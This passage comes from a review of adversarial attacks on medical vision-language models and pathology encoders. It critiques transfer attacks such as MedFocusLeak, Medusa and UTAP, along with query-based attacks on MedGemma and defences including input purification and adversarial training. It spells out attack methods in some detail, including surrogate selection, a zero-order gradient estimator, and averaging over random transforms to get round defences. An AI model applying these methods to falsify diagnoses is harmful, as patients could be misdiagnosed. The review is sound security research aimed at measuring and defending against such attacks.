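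That reading may be wrong, because the judge doesn't seem to have followed the scale. When the team removed the largest CLIP model from the surrogates, MedFocusLeak's score on Gemini fell to 0.04. Removing a surrogate should weaken the attack and leave more reports unchanged, which would put the score near 0.2 or 0.3. The judge was also told to give "a very low score" when nothing has changed, so it may have scored such reports near zero. We therefore don't know what an ineffective attack would score.

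A control with random noise in the same ten patches would resolve this and show how much a report varies when the image changes in a way that shouldn't matter. This matters because the judge is given only the two reports, not the scan or the correct findings. If the victim misdiagnoses the clean scan but happens to get the altered one right, the judge can count that as a successful attack.

Zhang and colleagues had four models judge whether captions from their attack still fitted the photographs, and any two of the models agreed about 90% of the time. But this was a yes-or-no question about everyday scenes. Models could well agree less often on whether a change from "mild" to "moderate" deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.8, and agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right.

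Counting specific clinical errors would be more informative. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) designed an attack to cause such errors in chest CT report generators. They altered both the scan and the prompt, making two generators leave out high-risk findings such as nodules, or invent them.

The reporting of MedFocusLeak's results also has problems. In the ultrasound results, the columns for BioMedLlama-Vision and GPT-5 are labelled "(predicted)" without explanation, so those figures may not be measurements. MedFocusLeak defines its combined score as the geometric mean of the text score and a measure of image similarity, but most of the published figures match a plain product. For InternVL, the reported score is 0.67, which is the product of 0.79 and 0.85, whereas the geometric mean would be 0.82. The paper also describes its combined score of 0.408 on GPT-5 as nearly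 double the best earlier attack's 0.225, but its own results give an earlier method, AttackVLM, 0.33.

### What the clinicians thought

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated 30 cases for each type of scan and each of three attacks, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Harm done by the text | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
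| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

These ratings are better evidence of clinical harm than the judge's scores. On the text scale, 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error, so MedFocusLeak's typical report was between the two. In one example, the attack changed a brain MRI report that mentioned a possible tumour into one that described a normal scan.

The image ratings don't support the claim that the noise is imperceptible. A score of 5 means the altered image is indistinguishable from the original, and 3 means the changes are noticeable but the scan is still readable. The interns' score was 3.5, so they evidently noticed changes in many of the images. But they were comparing each image with its original, and a busy radiologist who saw only the altered scan might miss the same noise.

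### Which parts of the attack matter

The team repeated the test on three victims with parts of the method removed or the budget reduced. The scores are again the judge's.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.39 |
| Image part of the target only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text part of the target only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
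| Without the attention term | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Complete, 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Complete, 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The text in the target contributes more than the image. On MedVLM-R1, a target made from text alone did almost as well as the full one. Since the target starts as words printed on a white page, the noise may work a little like writing that is too faint for a person to read but that the encoder still detects, though the team didn't test this.

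The attack also needs a large perturbation budget. At 8/255, its scores on Gemini and MedVLM-R1 are close to the score for an unchanged report.

Removing any one of the four surrogates cut the score on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.74 to between 0.32 and 0.52. The LAION model mattered most, perhaps because it is the largest and the only one that OpenAI didn't train.

MedFocusLeak's success with background noise is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the background of a photograph transferred poorly. Concentrating the noise on the main subject raised their success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 31.2% to 39.0%. The attacks' different goals may explain this. Zhang and colleagues try to destroy the evidence in the image, so they have to put the noise where that evidence is. MedFocusLeak leaves the evidence intact and adds false evidence elsewhere, with an extra term to make the model focus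 on it. Its score drops without that term, which is consistent with this explanation.

The noise budgets also differ. Zhang and colleagues limit the average change over the whole image to 8/255. If they spread a fifth of the noise evenly and put the rest on a quarter of the image, pixels in that quarter could change by about 27 levels. Pixels in MedFocusLeak's patches can change by at most 16.

MedFocusLeak needs a background to work with. Its developers expect it to do worse on pathology slides, where tissue often fills the frame.

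### Chest X-rays with a correct answer

Classification avoids the problem of scoring free text, because each image has one correct label. The MedFocusLeak paper includes a classification test on 100 chest X-rays, in which an attack succeeded if the victim model chose the wrong class. MedFocusLeak beat M-Attack and FOA-Attack on every model and succeeded on more than 90% of images against BioMedLlama-Vision.

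Zhang and colleagues also attacked 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of the altered images. In one case, it correctly reported lung opacity on the clean image, then diagnosed COVID-19 with high confidence on the altered one and described matching findings.

That 61% probably overstates the effect of the attack, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the unaltered X-rays GPT-4.1 got wrong. Random guessing among four diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time. They used their standard settings for the X-rays, which normally involve a single surrogate. With those settings, the attack raised GPT-4o's error rate on everyday photographs from 2% to 32%. X-rays may be easier to disrupt than photographs, but a general-purpose model is also likely to confuse viral pneumonia with COVID-19 without an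 attack.

The MedFocusLeak test has a similar gap, since the paper doesn't give the victims' normal error rates. The comparison with the other two attacks helps somewhat. All three would share the victim's ordinary mistakes, so the difference between their results must come from the noise each attack adds.

### Whether MedFocusLeak came first

*When Background Matters* claims to be the first systematic study of transferable attacks on medical VLMs. This is wrong as a general claim, because Huang, Wang and colleagues had already made attacks on LLaVA-Med and tested them on four other medical models in *Medical MLLM is Vulnerable* (2024). Their main aim was to get models to answer harmful requests, so their work has less to do with diagnosis. But Medusa, the retrieval attack by Shang and colleagues, appeared in November 2025 and aimed to cause false diagnoses. MedFocusLeak may still be the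 first transfer attack on medical VLMs to confine its noise to the background.

### MedGemma with and without its weights

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, attacked MedGemma using its own weights and by transfer. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. The attacks that used MedGemma's weights succeeded more than 80% of the time.

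For the transfer test, they made the perturbations on OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP), BiomedCLIP and BLIP, a general vision-language model. They did not reuse the images made on MedGemma. The transferred attacks succeeded on:

- GPT-5, 44% of the time
- MedGemma, 37%
- Claude 4.1 Opus, 17%
- Claude 4 Sonnet, 6%

On MedGemma, losing access to the weights thus cut the attacker's success rate by more than half. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the attack nearly always failed. These rates are very uncertain, because 6% of 18 cases is a single case. With so few, a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26% would be compatible with the Sonnet result, and one from 25% to 66% with the GPT-5 result. (The 37% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 18, but it does equal 20 out of 54, so they may have tested each case three times.)

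Medical training didn't clearly protect MedGemma, which did worse than both Claude models and slightly better than GPT-5. But MedGemma was the most resistant model to prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in the text or the image, and Claude 4.1 Opus was the least resistant.

None of the three surrogates is closely related to MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, which Google made from the public SigLIP. SigLIP is therefore an obvious surrogate for an attacker without MedGemma's weights, and the results on fine-tuned versions of SAM suggest that it might work considerably better than BiomedCLIP. There appears to be no published test of this.

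An attacker who can query MedGemma doesn't need a surrogate at all. The 2026 paper *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes an attack that uses only the scores the model assigns to its possible next words. To estimate the gradient, such attacks typically take a random pattern $u$ and a small number $\sigma$, and compare the loss on either side of the image:

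$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal L(x+\sigma u)-\mathcal L(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\ u.$$

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.60. If adding the pattern lowers it to 0.58 and subtracting the pattern raises it to 0.61, the attacker adds more of the pattern and then tries another.

The attack favours low-frequency patterns, which can be described with far fewer numbers than the roughly 2.4 million values in MedGemma's input. It changed more than 40% of the previously correct answers to multiple-choice questions from the MedXpertQA benchmark, whose images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. The targets were the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and a small general model, Qwen3-VL. The attack worked better when it could alter colours than when it could change only brightness.

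This 40% counts only answers that were correct before the attack, so it excludes the model's ordinary mistakes and is easier to interpret than most of the transfer results. It isn't directly comparable with Shiroshima and Takemoto's 37%, because the images and tasks were different. The attack works only on a system that reveals next-word scores, which a hospital product might not do.

### Tests on models released in 2026

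Results on ordinary images suggest that newer general-purpose models are at least as easy to attack as older ones. Using three CLIP surrogates, Zhang and colleagues successfully attacked GPT-5.4 on 81.7% of photographs and the much older GPT-4o on 80.0%.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, got similar results with a targeted attack, in which the victim must describe a scene that the attacker has chosen. They compared their method, O-Attack, with M-Attack, one of the baselines in the MedFocusLeak study, using the same three CLIP surrogates for both:

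| Victim | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |

Most earlier attacks match the target only at the surrogate's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that images and captions already align well several layers earlier, and that some of these layers resemble a victim's encoder more closely than the last one does. O-Attack therefore matches the target at several late layers. It also penalises uneven similarity across surrogates, so scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 are better than 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, although both sets average 0.6. Unlike the gradients in Medusa's penalty, similarity scores can be compared across models.

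Claude 4.6 had the highest attack success rate of the three models here, so the success rates of only 6% and 17% in Shiroshima and Takemoto's test may not mean that Claude models are robust. The models and images differ between the tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between M-Attack and O-Attack shows how much a low success rate can depend on the method.

Nie and colleagues found that giving a model more reasoning effort didn't reliably protect it and sometimes made the attack more effective. This casts doubt on an explanation in the MedFocusLeak study, which says MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had low scores because they reason before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have scored lower than the open models for another reason, such as encoders that differ more from CLIP.

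No published transfer tests appear to use medical images against a model released in 2026. The results on photographs may not carry over, because errors in a medical report must be subtler to go unnoticed. O-Attack can make a model describe a market that isn't in the picture, but a doctor would notice such an error in a chest X-ray report at once. To cause harm, the attacker has to change a detail such as a nodule's size or which side of the body it is on, and CLIP models trained on everyday images may not represent such details well enough to guide the noise.

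## Whether shared pretraining is what makes the attacks transfer

When many clinical tools use one pretrained model, it seems natural that an attack on that model would endanger them all. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* warns of "centralized vulnerabilities" for this reason. The warning combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Reach: one perturbation harms more tasks when the tasks share an encoder.
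- Ease: an attacker needs to know less about a system built on a public model.
- Correlated failure: systems at different hospitals go wrong on the same image.

### What would test each claim

To test reach, a team needs images labeled for several tasks. The team would compare one encoder with five heads against five separate networks that have the same design and accuracy but share no weights. In both setups, the attacker gets the weights behind one task and makes one perturbation per image at a fixed budget. The team then counts how many of the five answers change from right to wrong. If the average is 4 with the shared encoder and 1.5 with the separate networks, sharing has added 2.5 failed tasks per image. Pulfer and colleagues tested only the shared setup, using photographs, and found that one perturbation ruined both classification and segmentation.

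Ease depends on how much of the damage survives when the attacker loses access to the victim's weights:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{score lost to an attack made on the surrogate}}{\text{score lost to an attack made with the victim's own weights}}.$$

Malik and colleagues trained 3D segmentation networks from scratch, and $\rho$ for these networks was at most 0.11 on abdominal CT (4.4 points out of 41.3). If shared pretraining makes attacks easier, $\rho$ should be clearly higher for a victim fine-tuned from the attacker's model than for a similar victim with a different origin.

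Suppose the systems at two hospitals each fail on 30% of attacked images. Both would fail on 9% of the images if their failures were independent, and on 30% if they always failed together. Some images are hard for every model, which raises the overlap even between systems with nothing in common. To measure correlated failure fairly, the two systems' overlap should therefore be compared with the overlap between unrelated systems that fail equally often.

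Wang and colleagues tested the encoders on the same 7,180 patches, so the error rates set a lower limit on this overlap. With the noise pattern made on the pathology encoder UNI2-h, that encoder's classifier got 87.7% of the patches wrong and Virchow2's got 74.5% wrong. These figures add up to 162%, so both classifiers were wrong on at least 62% of the patches. For Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, the overlap is at least 26%. It would be 38% if their errors were unrelated and 51% if the errors coincided as much as possible.

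Different teams pretrained these three encoders separately, so shared pretrained weights can't be why the attacks transfer between them. Something else the encoders have in common must be enough to cause transfer.

### The matched experiment

One experiment could test all three claims. It needs three groups of models that do the same tasks, with the same architecture and about the same accuracy on clean images:

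- Related models, all fine-tuned from one public encoder.
- Unrelated models, each fine-tuned from its own encoder. The encoders' developers used the same pretraining method on slides or scans from different hospitals.
- Models trained from scratch on the task's own images.

The team would attack every model with noise made on the public encoder $P$ and, at the same budget, with noise made on an outside encoder $Q$ that none of the models descend from. If $L(G, S)$ is the accuracy that group $G$ loses to noise made on surrogate $S$, the effect of shared weights is

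$$D = \big[L(\text{related}, P) - L(\text{related}, Q)\big] - \big[L(\text{unrelated}, P) - L(\text{unrelated}, Q)\big].$$

Suppose the related models lose 60 points to noise from $P$ and 25 to noise from $Q$, while the unrelated models lose 30 and 25. Then $D = (60 - 25) - (30 - 25) = 30$, so shared weights explain half of the 60 points. The first bracket allows for the related models being easy to fool with any noise. The second allows for $P$ being a better surrogate than $Q$ against every victim. The models trained from scratch would show whether pretraining itself makes a model more or less robust, regardless of whether other models use the same encoder.

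None of the main transfer studies includes this comparison. Much of the material for it already exists in pathology. *THUNDER* (2025), a public benchmark, compares 23 foundation models on 16 datasets and includes robustness tests.

### Why the published results can't be ranked

The table gives one result from each of the main studies, including one in which Liu and colleagues used the encoder's own weights to attack a single patch of a slide.

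| Attack | Surrogate and victim | Budget | Clean score | Under attack | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered patch | Same encoder, unknown head (TITAN, tumour detection) | 4/255 as stated | 98.3% correct | 41.8% correct | Clean accuracy |
| UMI-GRAT | SAM and its fine-tuned descendant SAMed | 10/255 | Dice 81.9 | Dice 5.2 | Clean score, older attacks, repeat runs |
| UTAP | Independent encoders (UNI2-h and Virchow2) | 20/255 | 97.2% correct | 25.5% correct | Clean accuracy, random noise |
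| Medusa | Independent image-text models (victim MONET) | 8/255 | Not reported | Pneumonia reported for 63% of healthy scans | Older attacks without a pneumonia target |
| MedFocusLeak | General CLIP models and GPT-5 | 16/255, background only | None | About 0.48 out of 1 from an AI judge | Older attacks, ratings by medical interns |

UTAP and the one-patch attack are hard to compare by how far they lowered scores. UTAP lowered its victim's score by 72 points, and the one-patch attack lowered its victim's by 57, even though the attacker had the encoder's weights. But UTAP could change every pixel of the victim's input, at five times the stated budget, while the one-patch attack changed about a thousandth of a slide. The scores also have different floors, since guessing gets about 11% right among nine tissue types and 50% right when the answer is yes or no, while a Dice score can fall to zero.

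The success rate of a single experiment depends on how success is defined. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of clean images and 45% of attacked ones, and the attack corrects none of its mistakes. The attack lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points and makes the classifier wrong on 25% of the images it had classified correctly. If every wrong answer counts as a success, the success rate is 55%, although 40% of the answers were wrong before the attack.

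### A large comparison without clean accuracy

The last definition is a problem in the broadest recent study of transfer between medical image classifiers, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on tissue patches, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, using seven attacks at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Each network served as the surrogate for every network of its own type, which made 3,500 combinations.

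Transferred attacks succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time between transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to share weaknesses, so an attacker who has one transformer can reliably fool the others.

The effect of the noise budget makes this doubtful. When the budget was increased sixteenfold, the success rate of transferred attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on transformers. Curl and colleagues take this to mean that a perturbation's size is a poor predictor of whether it will work. A simpler explanation is that the models were already wrong about most of the images.

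All seven networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Curl and colleagues ran them without fine-tuning on medical images. Such a network can't identify tissue types or skin lesions, because its last layer either still outputs everyday object classes or is untrained. Random guesses would be wrong 89% of the time on the nine tissue types, 86% on the seven kinds of skin lesion and 80% on the five retinal grades. Curl and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success and don't report clean accuracy. The six attacks that used a single surrogate had transfer success rates of 80.5% to 81.4%, which is about what guessing would produce.

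Another problem is that the attack behind their strongest transfer result seems to have combined the gradients of all the networks of one type, which would make the victim one of the surrogates. That attack succeeded 92.3% of the time on other models, almost as often as the 93.4% with the victim's own weights.

Even with clean accuracy, the study couldn't separate the effect of shared design from that of shared pretraining, because every model had been pretrained on ImageNet and Curl and colleagues never tested noise generated on a transformer against a convolutional network. Their transfer rates are therefore almost no evidence of whether shared pretraining makes the attacks transfer.

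### Giving a healthy image a diseased embedding

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, provide better evidence on how far the attacks reach. For two medical transformers, they altered each test image until its embedding came close to that of an image with a different diagnosis, much as Lei and colleagues' attack does with a threat image.

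For MIL-VT, a model that grades photographs of the retina, the attack cut accuracy on one dataset from 81.3% to about 5%. On 74% of the images, the model gave the target image's diagnosis. The altered images' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to those of their target images and 0.34 to those of the original images. On a second dataset, where the task was only to detect whether the eye was diseased, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 27.0%.

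The changes to the images were small. The smaller of the two perturbation budgets was 0.02, or about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the other, five times larger, made almost no difference. The image quality figures for the first dataset correspond to a typical change of about two levels out of 255.

The results for the other transformer, MedViT, are less reliable. On skin lesions, Shams and colleagues report that 51.5% of altered images kept their correct label and 73.5% received the target's label. The two labels always differ, so these shares can't add up to more than 100% on the same images. The shares for blood cells also add up to too much, at 103%. Shams and colleagues may have measured the two shares on different sets of images.

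An attack like this should cause errors in every head that uses the embedding, but Shams and colleagues didn't test several diagnostic tasks on one altered image. They also suggest that the attack can transfer to models with a similar architecture, but every attack in the study used the victim's own weights. They call the method "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on each model when the attack is computed anew for that model. This is a much weaker claim than one perturbation working on both models.

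### Pretrained models and models trained from scratch

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) comes closer to the matched experiment, although it concerns ImageNet weights and not medical foundation models. It used everyday photographs to make universal perturbations for classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and for classifiers of the same design trained from scratch. On skin lesions, the perturbations changed about 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers, but only 50% of the answers from the model trained from scratch, even at twice the strength. On chest X-rays, the figures were about 50% and 22%.

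This suggests that starting from ImageNet weights made it easier to attack these models without medical images. On retinal scans, though, noise of twice the strength changed 75% of the answers from the model trained from scratch, compared with 40% to 60% for the fine-tuned one. The different strengths make that result hard to interpret. The attacker always had the victim's weights, so the study doesn't measure transfer between models.

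### Shared design

The damage that UTAP did to two convolutional networks rules out the transformer design as the whole explanation. A common design doesn't even guarantee that two encoders represent tissue in similar ways. Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, compared 12 patch encoders, mainly pathology models, with several measures of similarity. One measure, linear CKA, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two encoders arrange the same images in much the same way. To find the effect of design, Chanda and Madiraju took the average similarity of pairs with the same type of architecture and subtracted the average for all other pairs:

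$$\Delta_{arch} = \operatorname{mean}(S_{ij} \mid \text{same architecture}) - \operatorname{mean}(S_{ij} \mid \text{different architecture}).$$

Across 42 combinations of images and measures, a shared pretraining objective raised similarity by 0.076 on average and a shared architecture by 0.051. The shared objective raised similarity in all 42 combinations, while the shared architecture lowered it in seven.

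The clearest test of architecture compares four encoders trained only on images. Virchow and Virchow2 were the only two with exactly the same architecture, yet their linear CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are, was about 0.2 lower than the average for the other pairs. Noise generated using UNI2-h reduced both encoders' accuracy to almost the same level. Two encoders can therefore represent clean tissue images quite differently and still be about equally vulnerable to the same noise.

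### Shared training method

The weakness might instead come from DINOv2, the training method that UNI2, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath share. The smaller damage to CONCH fits this explanation. The uneven transfer in Lei and colleagues' experiment on photographs also fits, because the encoders there differed only in their self-supervised method.

The similarity measurements are less clear. Chanda and Madiraju found that models with the same training objective were more alike on average, but Mishra and Lotter found that two models trained in the same way weren't reliably more alike, with UNI2 and Virchow2 as the clearest exception.

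Mishra and Lotter also included a DINOv2 model trained on everyday photographs, and their results help predict how noise made on it would affect pathology encoders. Its correlation was 0.503 with PLIP and below 0.3 with the other pathology encoders. If similar embeddings cause transfer, the noise should work best on PLIP. If a shared training method matters more, the noise should do more damage to UNI2 and Virchow2, which were also trained with DINOv2, than to PLIP, which was trained on images and captions.

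Attacks crafted on general-purpose encoders can transfer to medical models. MedFocusLeak used only general-purpose CLIP models as surrogates and still changed the reports of medical VLMs. But medical VLMs often contain a general-purpose encoder or one derived from it, so we can't infer from this result how well the attack would work on an encoder trained only on medical images.

### What clean images can't show about noise

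Chanda and Madiraju also tried to match embeddings across encoders. They gave one encoder a patch and searched for the same patch among 5,000 embeddings from another. Without adjustment, they did no better than chance. After they fitted a linear map from each encoder into a common space of 64 dimensions, the best method ranked the right patch first 99.7% of the time.

This might seem to explain why attacks transfer. If a matrix $M$ turns the embeddings of encoder $A$ into those of encoder $B$, so that $E_B(x) \approx M E_A(x)$, then noise that moves $A$'s embedding by $\Delta z$ should move $B$'s by $M\Delta z$. But that holds only if

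$$E_B(x+\delta) \approx M\,E_A(x+\delta)$$

is also true, and Chanda and Madiraju fitted their maps to ordinary tissue. An attacked patch contains a pattern that no real tissue has, so the two encoders may respond to it in unrelated ways. A team could check this by fitting $M$ on clean patches and measuring how much worse the translation gets on attacked ones.

There is some reason to expect that it would get worse. Chanda and Madiraju compared five encoders at three magnifications, and average linear CKA fell from 0.609 at 5× to 0.553 at 20×. The encoders' representations are more similar for the broad layout of tissue than for fine cellular detail. Wang and colleagues made their pattern on patches at 20×, and much of it is fine detail.

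### Overlapping data and identical preparation

Shared pretraining data is an unlikely explanation for transfer among the main pathology encoders. According to Mishra and Lotter, UNI was trained on over 350,000 slides from Mass General Brigham, Virchow on 3.1 million from Memorial Sloan Kettering, and Prov-GigaPath on 171,189 from the Providence health system. Overlap is more of a concern for models trained on captioned images, such as BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP. In pathology, KEEP was trained partly on the collection used to train PLIP.

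The data used to train the heads could matter too. Wang and colleagues trained every encoder's linear head on the same collection of colorectal patches, and took the 900 patches used to make the noise from that collection. Hospitals would train their heads on different patients, with different stains and scanners, so their classifiers might fail on different images even with the same encoder. Repeating the test with a separate training set for each head would show how much of the joint failure depends on sharing this data.

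The victim models also received the noise almost unaltered. When Wang and colleagues moved to larger tumour images, they cropped them to 224 pixels so that the noise pattern would fit without resizing. If every hospital prepares images the same way, the noise reaches every encoder intact, and the attack's success could look like a weakness in the encoders themselves. Running each encoder with both Prov-GigaPath's resizing procedure and the one for UNI and Virchow2 would separate the effect of image preparation from that of the weights.

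### How deeply the victim was fine-tuned

A victim model derived from a public model may differ from it a little or a lot, so results for one derived model don't necessarily hold for others. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests on photographs, full fine-tuning nearly stopped the attack, while LoRA gave little protection. UMI-GRAT succeeded against SAMed, which was also adapted with LoRA, so SAMed may be one of the easier victims to attack.

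Fine-tuning can also change how robust an encoder is in general. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training meant to make pathology encoders ignore differences between stains and scanners. After this training, all seven encoders lost less performance under adversarial attack on 9 of 16 datasets. The largest improvement was on PCam, a set of lymph node patches, where the loss in F1 score shrank by 18.4 points on average. A fine-tuned model that resists adversarial noise made on the public model it came from could therefore be more robust in general, and its resistance may not be due to the difference between the two models' weights. Also attacking the fine-tuned model using its own weights would help to separate these explanations.

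Evidence from ordinary image problems, such as blur and scanner noise, is mixed on which kind of fine-tuning is safer. In *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), these problems reduced medical segmentation models' overlap with the true regions by 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. *MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA was among the most robust methods for medical image classification, while full fine-tuning ranked in the middle.

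Neither result concerns deliberate attacks. Blur doesn't depend on any model's weights, whereas transferred noise works best when the victim model still resembles the surrogate. LoRA could therefore protect a classifier against poor scans but leave it open to an attacker who has the public encoder. To measure that risk, a team could fine-tune SAM on the same CT scans to several depths, from LoRA to full fine-tuning, and attack each version with noise made on the original model.

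## Defences and what they cost

The easiest defences to add leave the model unchanged and alter each image before it reaches the encoder. Adversarial noise is usually fine and precise, so compressing or resizing the image may disrupt it. The same step can also remove detail that a diagnosis depends on, so a fair test should measure accuracy on clean images as well as attacked ones. It should also include an attacker who knows about the defence, because many defences stop working once attackers adapt to them.

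### Cleaning up the image

Shang and colleagues put four such defences in front of the retrieval systems that Medusa attacks:

- Random resizing and padding changes the image's size and adds a border, so the noise no longer lines up as the attacker intended.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels.
- ComDefend uses a small network to compress the image and rebuild it.
- DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones.

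The table shows how often healthy X-rays still led to a pneumonia report, for Medusa and for the older method SVRE.

| Defence | LLaVA-Med: Medusa | LLaVA-Med: SVRE | LLaVA: Medusa | LLaVA: SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 21% | 51% | 21% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 55% | 24% | 51% | 21% |
| ComDefend | 57% | 22% | 44% | 19% |
| DiffPure | 43% | 17% | 39% | 14% |

We can't tell exactly how much the defences helped, because the paper doesn't give the retriever or the perturbation budget for this test. The retriever was probably BiomedCLIP, because SVRE did worse with MONET, even without a defence, than in this test, and it nearly always succeeded with PMC-CLIP. If the budget was 8/255, DiffPure cut Medusa's success rate with LLaVA-Med from 66% to 43%, and the other three defences cut it to between 52% and 57%.

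Shang and colleagues measured the systems' normal accuracy only with the defences switched off, so how much the defences reduce it is also unknown. All the attacked scans came from healthy patients, so a defence that erased every sign of pneumonia would have looked perfect in this test.

Bit-depth reduction can remove image detail along with adversarial noise. Suppose the defence rounds each of the 256 grey levels down to a multiple of 16. If an attacker changes a pixel from 114 to 122, the change vanishes because both values become 112, but a change from 120 to 128 doubles because 120 becomes 112 and 128 stays the same. Two tissues that differ by ten levels may also end up the same shade. In MedGemma's CT format, 16 levels equal 128 Hounsfield units in the red channel.

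An attacker who knows that the system applies a random change $T$ can build it into the attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{T}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

At each step, the attacker tries several random versions of the change and averages the gradients. Hu and colleagues already resized images at random while attacking CLIP, so random resizing is probably the easiest of the four defences to get around. Shang and colleagues don't describe a version of Medusa that accounts for the defences. An attacker who knew about them could do at least as well as the table shows.

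In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well changing the input protects against attacks and how much it reduces accuracy on clean images. The target was a traffic sign classifier built on a public encoder, and one of the attacks was AdvEncoder, which adds the same noise to every image. They tried 19 kinds of image change, including blur, compression and random noise, at five strengths. Even at full strength, none brought AdvEncoder's success rate below 40%. At the mildest setting, artificial fog and snow lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 50% on average, though these are not realistic defences for a hospital.

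Random noise worked better against Liu and colleagues' one-patch attack, and it may reduce performance only slightly in pathology, where encoders tolerate such noise well. But an attacker who expected the noise could average over it, as with random resizing.

The attack in *When Background Matters* changes only patches outside the region that matters for the diagnosis, so a more specific defence would be to blank out everything outside that region. This would remove the noise, but also any unexpected finding elsewhere in the scan. The attacker could also respond by attacking the model that outlines the region.

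### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model's weights instead of the image. Its goal is to find the weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the ordinary white-box attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. The developer runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images, updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats this with the next batch. PGD computes new noise for each batch against the latest weights, so the model can't lower the loss by learning to ignore one fixed pattern.

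In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to a medical VLM. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose model, and used about 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight types of medical image. They first trained the model to reproduce correct answers. For one version, they then added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and another model scores the reasoning. They attacked the model with PGD during both stages.

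| Model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, no further training | 68.75% | 54.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answers | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| SafeMed-R1, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three points and raised accuracy under attack by more than 56 points. On 16 high-end graphics cards, it took 192 hours for each type of image, a third longer than the 144 hours needed for ordinary training.

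These very good results may reflect a weak attack. It left the ordinary fine-tuned models at about 25% accuracy, the same as guessing among four options. An attacker with the model's weights can usually do much more damage. Loughzali and colleagues, for example, reduced a version of LLaVA-Med to 1% without using its language model. The size of the noise is also uncertain. Pramana and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.01, which would be about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But they write in the main text that PGD altered the image, and in the appendix that it altered the "input embeddings".

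They tested the defended model only against PGD, the attack used in its training, and mention this as a limitation. They didn't test it against noise generated on another model. A model that withstands a strong white-box attack should usually withstand transferred noise of the same size, so the result is encouraging for defence against transfer attacks if the PGD attack was strong enough.

The version that reasons before answering lost 7 points under attack, compared with 10.5 for the version that answers directly. Pramana and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model compensate for misleading visual cues. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reliably protect general-purpose models.

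### How the cost grows with the noise

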